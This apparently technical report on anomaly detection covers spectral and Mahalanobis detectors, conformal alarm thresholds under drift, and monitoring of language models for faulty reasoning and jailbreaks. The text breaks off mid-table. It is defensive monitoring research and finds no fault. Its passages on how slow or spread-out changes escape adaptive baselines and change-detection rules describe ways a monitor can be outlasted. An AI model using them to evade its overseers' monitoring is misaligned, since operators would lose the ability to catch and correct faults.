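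Taking logarithms makes proportional relationships between powers easier to describe with a covariance matrix. If high-frequency power is usually about a tenth of low-frequency power, their logarithms differ by a roughly constant amount at every level of traffic. Without logarithms, the scatter around the relationship would grow with the power.

The same calculation works across channels. If latency and response length usually fluctuate together, a window in which response length varies as usual but latency hardly moves will stand out. But band power doesn't capture the timing of fluctuations. If latency began to fall whenever response length rose, with fluctuations of the usual size, every band power would stay the same and the detector would miss the change.

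### A detector written by a language model

In *Have an LLM Write Your Anomaly Detector*, Berghaus (2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to write a program that combines the methods in this way. The finished detector is short and runs without the language model. It has one version for single sequences and another for multivariate data.

The single-sequence version computes 19 features per window. Eleven are the logarithms of the shares of power in eleven frequency bands, which get wider as frequency rises. The other eight are:

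- the spectral entropy and the spectral centroid;
- the largest share of power at any one frequency;
- the flatness, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the power divided by its ordinary mean;
- the logarithm of the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power;
- the slope of a straight line fitted to log power against log frequency;
- the logarithm of the window's standard deviation;
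- a "collapse" feature, which compares the standard deviation of the window's quietest quarter with that of the whole window, again on a logarithmic scale.

The collapse feature detects frozen values. If one quarter of a window is constant and the whole window has a standard deviation of 1, the feature drops to about −18.

The program subtracts each feature's median over the training windows and divides by a robust estimate of that feature's spread. It then shrinks the covariance matrix by mixing 95% of it with 5% of the identity matrix, so no direction can have a variance below 0.05. In the latency example, shrinkage would cut the d² of the unusual window from 90 to 46, still well above the threshold.

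The program repeats the calculation at five window lengths, because a brief fault barely affects a long window and a slow cycle doesn't fit into a short one. With at least 960 training steps, the lengths are 24, 48, 96, 192 and 300. Each length contributes

F⁶ × (1 + 8g)

to the anomaly score. F is the share of training scores at or below the new one. The factor g rises from 0 to 1 as the distance moves beyond the usual range and equals ½ at three robust standard deviations above the training median. A window at the median contributes about 0.02, while one far beyond all the training windows contributes almost 9. The program averages the five contributions and smooths the result slightly.

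Long windows leave few reference cases. At a length of 300, windows start 50 steps apart, so 1,000 training steps give only 15 windows for 19 features. The code then replaces the covariance matrix with the identity matrix, so the detector can't detect broken relationships between features. At that length, it needs at least 1,250 training steps to detect them.

The multivariate version computes the log power in six bands of each channel over 80-step windows, and uses one covariance matrix for all these features. There can be far more features than training windows. The MSL data, from the Mars rover Curiosity, average 55 channels and 3,119 steps per series, which gives 330 features but at most 76 training windows. The program adds 0.01 to every feature's variance to make the matrix invertible. A direction in which the training windows never varied therefore gets a weight of 100, whereas a pseudo-inverse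 would give it zero.

### Searching without real anomalies

The search began with a simple program that scored each value by its distance from the mean in standard deviations. In about an hour, the language model made roughly 100 edits, running the program after each one and reading its score. The model could see all its earlier attempts, and Berghaus kept the version with the highest score. He ran separate searches for single-variable and multivariate sequences.

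The scores came from synthetic anomalies that a generator inserted into the last 30% of each series' training data. For single sequences, these included frozen values, shuffled values, stretched or shifted cycles, passages copied from elsewhere in the series, level shifts and spikes. The search used no real anomaly labels, so an operator without a collection of known faults could run a similar one. But it favored detectors that found the kinds of anomaly the generator produced, so the chosen detector may miss other kinds.

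Berghaus reports that the detector catches cycles with the wrong phase. The power spectrum discards phase, so the detector probably responds to the breaks at the edges of the shifted passage. It might therefore miss a gradual shift.

Repeating the search with GPT 5.6 Terra and MiniMax-2.5 also produced different detectors. On single sequences, these averaged about 29 and 40, respectively, on the measure described below, compared with 54 for Opus. Each model had only one session per type of data, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

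### What the benchmark comparison isolates

Berghaus tested the detectors on TSB-AD, a benchmark from *The Elephant in the Room* (Liu and Paparrizos, 2024). Liu and Paparrizos assembled it from 40 datasets after checking the labels by hand and with detection algorithms. The single-sequence results are averages over eleven of its univariate datasets. *Generalist Representation, Specialist Detection* (2026) uses the same eleven and leaves out the other univariate datasets because they are channels split from multivariate recordings.

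The main measure is *VUS-PR*, the volume under the precision–recall surface. A precision–recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and the area under it summarises performance at all thresholds. In a time series, an alert slightly before or after the labelled anomaly lowers this area. *VUS* (Boniol, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a buffer on each side of the label and gives partial credit within it. With a buffer setting of 20 steps (ten on each side), an alert five steps early counts as √(1 − 5/20), or 0.87 of a hit. VUS-PR averages the area over buffer settings from zero to a maximum, so it doesn't require choosing a single threshold or buffer.

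Liu and Paparrizos prefer VUS-PR partly because random guessing does poorly on it. In a synthetic example, a random score reached 0.09 on VUS-PR but 0.72 on the corresponding measure based on the ROC curve. However, *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) shows that the buffers can reward broad scores that are poorly aligned with the anomalies, which is a concern for any detector that uses long windows.

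The table lists VUS-PR scores, from 0 to 100, for Berghaus's detector and the published methods he considered closest to it. Catch22 is a standard set of 22 time-series features.

| Detector | Average VUS-PR |
|---|---|
| 19 features with Mahalanobis distance | 53.9 |
| FFT detector | 35.0 |
| Spectral residual | 34.8 |
| Catch22 features with nearest-neighbour distance | 32.0 |
| Catch22 features with Mahalanobis distance | 28.4 |

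The first and last rows use the same distance and the same surrounding procedure, so the 25.5-point difference between them is due entirely to the choice of features. The comparison still somewhat favours the 19 features, because the search developed them together with the window lengths and other settings.

The table doesn't show that the Mahalanobis distance helps. With the catch22 features, it did slightly worse than a nearest-neighbour method, and Berghaus did not test his 19 features with any other distance. The comparisons also don't show how much of the detector's performance comes from the window's standard deviation alone. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that a simple moving variance was competitive on several of the same datasets, but Berghaus did not include one.

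The closest competitor overall was Time-RCD, a neural network pretrained on synthetic series, which averages about 50.5 on the same eleven datasets. The new detector leads by about three points, but Time-RCD would be ahead without two of the datasets, WSD and SED. The new detector needs no GPU and takes about five microseconds per step on one processor core.

### Uneven results

The averages hide large differences between datasets. This table compares the new detectors with the best of the nine other methods in Berghaus's main comparison.

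| Dataset | New detector, VUS-PR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| SED (simulated engine disk) | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| WSD (web services) | 60.9 | 30.0 |
| IOPS (web services and machines) | 49.5 | 43.0 |
| Yahoo (real and synthetic web traffic) | 75.2 | 87.9 |
| Stock (share trading) | 66.7 | 91.3 |
| NEK (network equipment) | 46.9 | 88.9 |
| MSL (Mars rover, multivariate) | 40.5 | 31.6 |
| SWaT (water treatment, multivariate) | 30.1 | 47.4 |

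The detector's VUS-PR of 66.7 on the Stock series was the lowest of the ten methods, and its standard F₁ score, which counts each time step separately, shows a worse result than the VUS-PR suggests. The detector's F₁ score was 16.9, compared with 66.2 for the best method, with each method's threshold chosen using the true labels to maximize its score. About 9.4% of the steps are anomalous, so flagging every step would give an F₁ score of about 17, and the detector did no better than that.

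Prices are commonly non-stationary and heavy-tailed, which could explain the failure, but Berghaus did not test this. The anomalies may also be too close together. By Liu and Paparrizos's figures, the Stock series have one anomaly about every 12 steps, each lasting 1.1 steps on average. Even the shortest window, at 24 steps, would typically contain two, leaving few normal windows to contrast with the anomalous ones. The search did not select for handling such close spacing, because its synthetic anomalies were at least 32 steps apart. The detector came second on the Yahoo series, where anomalies are also brief, at 2.5 steps on average, but there are only five or six in a typical series of 1,560 steps. This suggests that the close spacing of the Stock anomalies caused the failure rather than their short length, though the two datasets differ in other ways too.

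The poor result on NEK may instead be due to the shortness of its series. They average only 1,073 steps, so the longer windows provide too few cases to estimate a covariance matrix. Berghaus did not test this explanation either.

On a second benchmark, TAB, the multivariate detector ranked first with a VUS-PR of 0.499, and the best existing method scored 0.325. The single-sequence detector ranked second with 0.319, behind KMeans with 0.362. KMeans groups normal windows into clusters and measures a window's distance to the nearest cluster.

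### Which assumptions remain

Splitting the sequence into windows relaxes the assumption of stationarity. A service with busy days and quiet nights does not have constant variance, but the detector can learn both patterns if the training data include them. The method still depends on future normal windows resembling the training windows. Trends and sudden jumps within a window distort its spectrum, as they do in a longer sequence.

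Subtracting the mean from each window makes the detector insensitive to lasting changes in level. If latency jumps from one second to two and then fluctuates as before, only windows that contain the jump look unusual. An operator who cares about the level would have to add the window mean as a feature or monitor it separately.

Taking logarithms reduces the influence of extreme values, and the logarithm of a quantity with a power-law tail has a finite variance even when the quantity itself does not. But a spike still spreads power across all the frequencies in its window, and the logarithm of a single noisy Fourier component is skewed towards low values, so the features may not be Gaussian. Scaling by the median doesn't make the covariance matrix robust, because the program still computes it in the ordinary way.

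The single-sequence version ranks each distance among the training distances instead of using the chi-square distribution, so its scores can be meaningful even if the features aren't Gaussian. But the program also used the training windows to estimate the covariance matrix, so their distances tend to be too small and new normal windows will rank too high.

Both versions fit one Gaussian to all normal windows, so a window halfway between a typical day and a typical night could get a low score. Zozoulenko and colleagues study an alternative for time series that keeps the covariance matrix but measures the distance to the nearest reference case instead of the mean. This would suit a service with several normal patterns. KMeans does well on TAB's single sequences, which is consistent with a single Gaussian being a problem there but doesn't establish it.

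None of these results comes from the outputs of an AI system. The benchmarks contain industrial, web and medical series, and some financial and synthetic ones. The web-service records most resemble the latency or request counts of a deployed model, so the results on IOPS and WSD are the most relevant to monitoring those quantities. Log-probability sequences are less similar to the benchmarks, because many responses are shorter than the detector's longer windows and an operator would have to build the reference set from many separate responses instead of the earlier part of one continuous record.

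## Alarm thresholds when normal behaviour changes

An operator turns an anomaly score into an alarm by choosing a threshold, usually one meant to flag a fixed share of normal cases, such as 1%. The threshold can come from the chi-square distribution, from the scores of held-out trusted cases, or from a conformal p-value. All three methods assume that new normal cases resemble old ones.

### Three ways to set a threshold

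The chi-square threshold, about 136 for 100 features and a 1% false-alarm rate, can be set without held-out cases, but it is reliable only if the features are Gaussian and their mean and covariance are well estimated.

To set an empirical threshold, the operator scores trusted cases that were not used to estimate the mean and covariance, then takes a quantile of those scores. If 1% of 10,000 such cases score above 170, a threshold at the 99th percentile is 170. This method works for any score, including a Fourier score, and for any shape of distribution.

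A *conformal p-value* uses the same held-out cases, called the *calibration set*, and comes with a guarantee for calibration sets of any size. If the n calibration cases score s₁ to sₙ and a new case scores s, then

p = (1 + number of sᵢ ≥ s) / (n + 1).

The operator flags the case if p is at most t, the intended false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, state the guarantee for a new normal case as

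P(p ≤ t) ≤ t.

A new normal case is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 999 calibration cases, it has a 10/1,000 chance of ranking among the ten highest, which are the ranks with p ≤ 0.01.

The argument requires the n + 1 cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though each card changes the odds for the next.

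The method is slightly conservative when there are few calibration cases. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower bound on the false-alarm rate, which is t(n + 1), rounded down, divided by n + 1. With 150 calibration cases and t = 1%, the bound is 1/151, or 0.66%. With 50 cases, the bound is zero, and the detector can never flag anything at the 1% level because the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 2%.

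The guarantee also holds only on average over all the calibration sets an operator might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that an operator with an "unlucky" set can get too many false alarms for as long as the set is in use. With 99 calibration cases and t = 1%, the detector flags any case that scores above all of them, and about 14% of operators would have a false-alarm rate above 2%. With 999 cases, the rate usually lies between 0.5% and 1.7%. Bates and colleagues construct more cautious p-values that are valid for, say, 95% of calibration sets, but detectors that use them miss more anomalies.

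### What drift does to all three

Drift breaks exchangeability. If scores rise gradually, the newest case is more likely than the others to rank highest, so its p-value tends to be too small.

Suppose a detector uses 100 independent Gaussian features and raises an alarm when d² exceeds 136, which gives a 1% false-alarm rate. If the variance of every feature rises by 20%, d² becomes 1.2 times a chi-square variable, so it exceeds 136 whenever that variable exceeds 113. The false-alarm rate is then about 17%.

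An empirical or conformal threshold set before the change would fail in the same way, since it would also be close to 136 for these features. Recalibrating on recent cases would restore the 1% rate, provided those cases are normal.

### A correct false-alarm rate does not make a good detector

For a fixed score, all three methods change only the alarm threshold, not the ranking of cases, so the AUROC stays the same. If normal and anomalous scores both follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.7 catches about 6% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and one with an AUROC of 0.9 catches about 30%. At the same false-alarm rate, a detector that ranks cases at random catches 1%, and better calibration does not increase that.

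The false-alarm rate also has to suit the amount of traffic. Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day and ten of them are anomalous. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% gives about 1,000 false alarms a day and at most ten true ones, so at least 99% of alerts are false. To get no more false alarms than true ones, the operator would need a rate of 0.001% and a detector that still catches all ten anomalies at that rate. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires at least 99,999 calibration cases.

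An operator who cares mainly about wasted reviews can control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alerts that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) recommends this rate as a natural measure of error when there are many cases to test. The operator first chooses q, the share of false alerts they will tolerate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then sorts the p-values of m cases, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k cases with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure controls the false discovery rate on average with conformal p-values.

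This doesn't solve the shortage of data. With a million outputs and q = 10%, flagging ten cases requires p-values of at most one in a million. The calibration set would need about a million trusted cases, and each anomaly would have to score above all of them.

Pooling a day's p-values to test whether the day was normal is riskier. The p-values all depend on the same calibration set, so an unlucky set pushes them all in the same direction. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent. Bates and colleagues show that with three times as many new cases as calibration cases, a Fisher test with an intended error rate of 5% flags a normal batch as abnormal 20.5% of the time. As the batch grows, the error rate approaches 50%.

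### When successive cases resemble each other

Hourly latencies, or successive steps of one conversation, tend to resemble their neighbours. If the correlation between neighbours is φ and each further step multiplies it by φ again, the mean of n observations is about as precise as the mean of

n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones. With φ = 0.9, 1,000 observations carry the information of about 53. The standard error of the mean is then 0.14 standard deviations instead of 0.03. The loss depends on what the operator estimates. For the variance of a Gaussian sequence with the same correlation, 1,000 observations are worth about 105.

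Dependence also makes alarms come in bursts. If the scores themselves are Gaussian with φ = 0.9, a score above the 1% threshold is followed by another slightly more than half the time. The long-run false-alarm rate is still 1%, but ten exceedances in a calibration set may come from only a few episodes, so the estimated threshold is less reliable than one based on ten independent exceedances.

One remedy is to treat a whole episode as a single case, as Ho and colleagues did with the gauge-inspecting robot's videos, so that correlation between frames does not affect the decision. With only 45 successful videos for calibration, they could not guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/46, or about 2.2%. They also note that they cannot assume the videos are exchangeable, because lighting, operators and hardware change.

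### Why normal behaviour changes in AI services

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes *data drift*, a change in the inputs, from *concept drift*, a change in the relationship between inputs and the desired outputs. If an airline starts flying to Finland, its monitor will detect data drift. If the airline changes its refund rules, customers may ask the same questions, but the old answers will be wrong. If the model keeps giving them, an anomaly detector will classify its behaviour as normal.

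A change in the mix of harmless requests can raise a monitor's false-alarm rate. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied classifiers that estimate how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The monitor measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of a classifier's last 100 or 200 scores and that of a frozen reference. When Leong replaced uniform test traffic with a mixture of general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%.

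Creative writing was the main cause of the shift. Leong had already removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative ones, so unfiltered traffic would probably have caused a larger shift. He ran this test on only one classifier.

Language also matters, and its effect varies by classifier. When harmful prompts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, entered the stream, Leong's monitor raised an alarm after about 32 prompts with one classifier and 94 with another. The false-alarm rates of his four classifiers ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% under the same calibration procedure, but each threshold came from only 50 simulated streams, so some of this spread may be noise.

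The model can also change without any action by the operator. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates *version drift*, in which the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it, from *product drift*, in which the provider puts a different model behind the same name. As an example of product drift, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that DeepSeek has offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the underlying model several times. They add that a provider can alter behaviour without changing the model's weights, through system prompts, safety classifiers, document retrieval or request routing.

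All nine providers in the sample offered dated or numbered versions, which an operator can request to avoid such replacements, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently pointed to. Even a fixed version does not protect against delivery faults. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites an incident in which routing errors affected up to 16% of requests while the address customers used stayed the same.

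Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to measure how often models change unannounced. For more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints from ten providers and recorded the log-probabilities of the first token of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of the 37, 34 involved models with publicly available weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly.

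A monitor should catch some changes in behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which X users received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

Sending a fixed prompt separates changes in user traffic from changes in the model or the system that serves it. The input never changes, so a lasting change in the log-probabilities must come from the model or the serving system. If the user-traffic score moves while the fixed prompt gives the same results, the operator should look first for a change in user behaviour. The check costs about $0.14 per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1 prices, but it needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a large gateway returned them.

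### Ways to update the baseline

A *fixed baseline* keeps the original reference set and threshold. This gives the operator a constant standard of comparison, without which the tests in Leong's monitor are not valid. After harmless drift, however, it produces false alarms until somebody recalibrates it. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) describes another weakness, which is that an average taken from a single starting point can hide back-and-forth drift. Its method therefore checks for changes from many starting points.

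A *rolling window* re-estimates normal behaviour from the most recent cases. Zhang and colleagues needed one for agents that were still learning to play Atari games, because each improvement in play changed the activations. They kept flagged states in a separate buffer so that anomalies would not contaminate the estimate of normal. Doing so also excludes extreme normal cases from the estimate. With a single Gaussian feature and no drift, repeated updating would raise an intended 1% false-alarm rate to about 1.5%. A larger risk is that, after a sudden but harmless change, the detector flags all the new cases, so they never enter the estimate.

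*Exponential updating* gives recent cases more weight without a sharp cut-off. For the mean, the rule is

μₜ = (1 − λ)μₜ₋₁ + λxₜ,

and the covariance matrix follows the same pattern. A larger λ adapts faster but uses less data. With λ = 0.01, the estimate is about as precise as one from 199 equally weighted cases. For 100 features, that is close to the earlier example of 200 reference cases, in which a chi-square threshold flagged 97% of normal cases. A detector with many features therefore can't follow rapid drift in its full covariance matrix. It could update only the mean and the threshold, which need far fewer cases.

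*Separate baselines for each context* suit changes that the operator can identify, such as a change in the language of a request, the task, or the prompt version. A pooled threshold can meet its target false-alarm rate overall but have very different rates for different groups. If 90% of requests are in English and 10% in Finnish, an overall false-alarm rate of 1% could consist of 0.2% for English and 8.2% for Finnish. Separate baselines require more data because each needs its own reference set. Five languages, four tasks and three prompt versions make 60 baselines, and a new language starts with no reference data. For a planned update, the operator can collect the new baseline in advance by running trusted requests through the new version before switching.

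*Weighted conformal methods* keep old calibration cases but count them less. In the formula for p, each case then adds its weight to the sums instead of 1. Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring*, apply a bound on the resulting false-alarm rate:

t + Σᵢ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ).

Here wᵢ is the weight of calibration case i, between 0 and 1, and dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole sequence would change if that case and the new one swapped places. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the original guarantee holds. Otherwise, the operator should give low weights to cases with a high dᵢ, which are often the oldest cases in a drifting series.

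The smallest possible p-value is now 1/(1 + Σᵢ wᵢ), so forgetting limits how strict the threshold can be. If each step back in time multiplies the weight by 0.99, the weights add up to about 100 and the detector can barely reach a 1% false-alarm rate. A rate of 0.001% requires a memory of about 100,000 cases, which is about 2.4 hours of traffic for a service with a million outputs a day, but more than eleven years of hourly readings.

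Martinez Gil and colleagues choose the weights automatically so that recent p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for normal data. They applied the method to the errors of pre-trained forecasting models on seven collections of time series. The table compares the method with two fixed thresholds, all using the forecasting model Chronos. Calibration error is the gap between the intended and actual false-alarm rates. VUS-PR is the ranking measure used in Berghaus's tests, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

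| Method | False-alarm rate | Calibration error | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 12.3% | 0.075 | 0.438 |
| Fixed conformal | 11.1% | 0.038 | 0.420 |
| Adaptive conformal | 7.7% | 0.025 | 0.440 |

The false-alarm rates were measured at the threshold that gave each method its best detection score, chosen using the true labels. Adaptation clearly improved calibration but hardly changed VUS-PR. Results varied a lot between collections, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points in the false-alarm rate.

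Choosing weights by similarity to current traffic is harder with high-dimensional features. Leong tried to use the classifiers' internal representations to estimate how typical each calibration case was of the new prompts. For three of his four classifiers, the old and new prompts were perfectly separable, so every calibration case received the minimum weight and the correction did almost nothing. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped on the one type of shift he retested.

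*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the error level instead of the weights:

tₙ₊₁ = tₙ + γ(t − eₙ).

Here t is the target, tₙ is the level in use at step n, eₙ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026) notes that the long-run error rate meets the target under arbitrary shifts. With a 1% target and γ = 0.005, one error lowers the level by 0.495 percentage points, and 99 steps without an error restore it.

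The method was designed for prediction, where the true value arrives later and shows whether the prediction was wrong. In monitoring, the operator rarely finds out which alarms were false. If the operator counts every alarm as an error, the method keeps the share of outputs it flags at 1%, even if every output has become faulty. If the level starts at 1%, three alarms in a row would push it below zero, and the detector would then flag nothing for about 97 steps. Counting only the alarms that a reviewer has judged false would avoid this, but the adjustment would have to wait for the reviews.

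### Absorbing a slow deterioration

Every method that adapts to harmless drift can also adapt to harmful drift, because the two can't be told apart from the scores alone. Suppose a fault moves a daily quality measure by 0.05 standard deviations a day and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations. The table shows how far the measure lies from each baseline, ignoring random variation.

| Baseline | Day 10 | Day 30 | Day 100 |
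|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.50 | 1.50 | 5.00 |
| Previous 30 days | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Exponential, λ = 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

With the fixed baseline, the fault reaches the threshold on day 60. With the other two, it never does, because those baselines move along with the fault. Under exponential updating, the gap between the monitored value and the baseline settles at the daily drift divided by λ. At λ = 0.05, a fault can therefore grow by almost 0.15 standard deviations a day, or about 4.5 a month, without reaching the threshold.

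A sudden fault can also become part of the baseline. Martinez Gil and colleagues report that their method detects the start of an anomalous period but then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution". They count this as an advantage because it reduces alarms, but it helps only if somebody investigates the first alert, since the alarms can stop while the fault continues. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up adaptation by revising past predictions as new data arrive, which is useful for forecasting but would shorten the time a monitor has to raise alarms.

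The monitoring rule that Chauvin and colleagues used can also miss gradual changes. It compares each day's log-probabilities with the previous day's and reports a change if the difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also exceeds a fixed minimum. The rule suits abrupt model replacements, but a provider that spread the same change over several weeks might never trigger it.

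An operator can run two baselines side by side, a fast one for sudden faults and a fixed one for accumulated change. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) makes the fixed one more sensitive to small, lasting shifts:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k).

CUSUM adds up the standardised deviations zₜ from the baseline, after subtracting an allowance k from each, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In Leong's simulations, CUSUM detected a change affecting only 4% of cases after about 930 cases. His window comparison detected the shift reliably only when it affected 20% of cases.

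CUSUM accumulates harmless differences in the same way. On Leong's mixed traffic, its false-alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, a discrepancy he did not resolve. When the fixed baseline triggers an alarm, someone therefore has to look at the outputs to judge whether the new behaviour is acceptable.

The operator could make that judgement before each update by having people check a random sample of the outputs due to enter the new reference set. If a sample of 300 contains no faults, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of those outputs are faulty. This check would catch a widespread deterioration before it entered the reference set, but not a fault that affects ten outputs in a million.

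## Mahalanobis detection of unusual behaviour in language models and agents

Johnston and colleagues trained language models to answer questions correctly for some named characters and by a faulty rule for others. They knew which rule applied to each question, so they could measure how well the Mahalanobis distance detects a change in a model's reasoning.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on several sets of simple questions. The sets covered arithmetic, science, city populations, which hemisphere a city is in, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another. Sixteen names belonged to characters who answer correctly and sixteen to characters who follow the faulty rule.

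The reference set, called the trusted set, contained only correct characters, with four of the names and questions from the easiest quarter. The test set used questions from the hardest quarter and the last 12 names of each kind. This resembles the position of a supervisor who can check easy answers but not hard ones. Normal test cases therefore differ from the reference set in difficulty and name, and the detector should not flag them for either difference.

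Johnston and colleagues fitted a separate Gaussian to the trusted activations at each layer and also combined the layers' distances into one score. The trusted sets were small compared with the number of activations, so the covariance estimates were probably poor.

They compared the distance with the *local outlier factor* (LOF), which measures how densely reference cases surround a new case, relative to how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher one means the case is isolated. LOF needs no covariance matrix and can handle several clusters. On Mistral, the mean AUROC was 0.816 for the distance and 0.846 for LOF. On Llama, the figures were 0.741 and 0.762.

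### An average of perfect scores and chance

The averages hide a sharp split between tasks. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama with all layers combined.

| Task | Mahalanobis distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.919 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.488 |
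| Inference between sentences | 0.532 | 0.558 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.583 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.581 |
| Science | 0.365 | 0.572 |

The distance averaged 0.99 on the five arithmetic tasks and 0.49 on the other five, so the overall figure of 0.741 is not representative of any of the tasks.

Some results are near chance because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on the inference, hemisphere and science tasks, so there was no unusual behaviour to detect. Johnston and colleagues say they excluded such cases, but their published Llama averages match the table only if all ten tasks are included. Without those three tasks, Mahalanobis distance averages 0.857 and LOF 0.843, which reverses their order. LOF's small lead in the published Llama averages is therefore weak evidence that it is the better detector.

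Llama did change its answers with the character's name on the sentiment and population tasks, but the Mahalanobis distance largely failed to detect it. The population task was much easier on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.867 averaged over layers.

Detection worked best where the two kinds of question produced clearly separate activations. No detector did well when the squared distance between the two groups' means was below 1% of the total variance, and few did badly when it was above 10%. An operator can't measure this separation in advance, because that requires examples of the faulty behaviour.

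### Names and labels as shortcuts

Detectors tested on the original benchmark probably relied partly on the name "Alice", and using 32 names may not have completely removed this shortcut. The models saw all the names during fine-tuning, so they could have learned to sort the characters into two groups, and a detector might respond to the group instead of the reasoning. Mistral's result on modular addition fits this explanation, because the distance had an AUROC of 0.875, averaged over layers, even though Mistral did not learn the faulty rule for that task. Llama's results are evidence against it, since the distance stayed near chance on the hemisphere and inference tasks, where only the names differed.

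Detection was also slightly better on questions where the two rules agree (0.828 on Mistral) than where they differ (0.790). A detector of wrong answers would show the opposite pattern. Johnston and colleagues wanted to detect the faulty reasoning even when its answer is right, so this is not a flaw in their setting. But an operator who wanted to catch errors would have to review many correct answers.

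The science task shows how a change in the mix of answers can mislead a detector. More than 99% of its easy questions had the correct answer "true", and more than 99% of its hard ones had the correct answer "false". A correct answer to a test question therefore differed from the reference set, while a wrong "true" would have resembled it. On Mistral, which had learned the faulty rule, the AUROC averaged 0.464 over layers and was 0.384 at layer 25. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the shift in labels may have contributed to these low scores. An equally extreme shift in the population task did not harm detection as much.

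The same thing could happen to the airline's monitor. If nearly all the trusted refund decisions were approvals and most of this month's requests are ineligible, correct refusals could score as more anomalous than wrongful approvals.

### Why combining detectors adds little

Combining detectors can help if they miss different anomalies. Johnston and colleagues compared the AUROCs of pairs of detectors across tasks and layers, and found that three methods with very different formulas tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with LOF and 0.99 with a detector based on a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. This detector counts the active features that never appeared in the trusted set.

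These are correlations between AUROCs, so they don't prove that the detectors flag the same individual cases. If they do, combining them helps very little. Suppose two scores each have an AUROC of 0.80 and are normally distributed with equal variance among normal and anomalous cases. If the scores are independent within each group, averaging them raises the AUROC to 0.88. If their correlation within each group is 0.6, the AUROC rises to 0.83, and if it is 0.97, to 0.802.

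Attribution features, which estimate how much the model's answer would change if part of its activations were replaced, were less redundant. An LOF detector using them had a correlation of 0.60 with the Mahalanobis distance. Attribution detectors sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation detectors failed, but simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the results.

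Access to unlabelled test data helped more. One method rescales the test activations by the trusted covariance matrix, then gives extra weight to directions in which the test data vary more than expected. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The method could suit a review of past logs, but it can't detect the first failure. Anomalies were common in the test data, but in a deployed service they might be too rare to raise the variance noticeably.

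### Adding the distance to a safety classifier

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested the Mahalanobis distance on more realistic failures. They started with a *guard model*, a language model trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models have been trained on most known kinds of failure, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on about 85,000 conversations that excluded seven of those kinds.

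They fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's last-layer activations on safe conversations and added a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance to the guard model's own score. They chose the largest multiplier that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the seven failures. For comparison, they replaced the distance with *perplexity*, which measures how improbable the text is according to a language model.

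The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. All rows but the last give the share of unsafe conversations caught.

| Test conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% |
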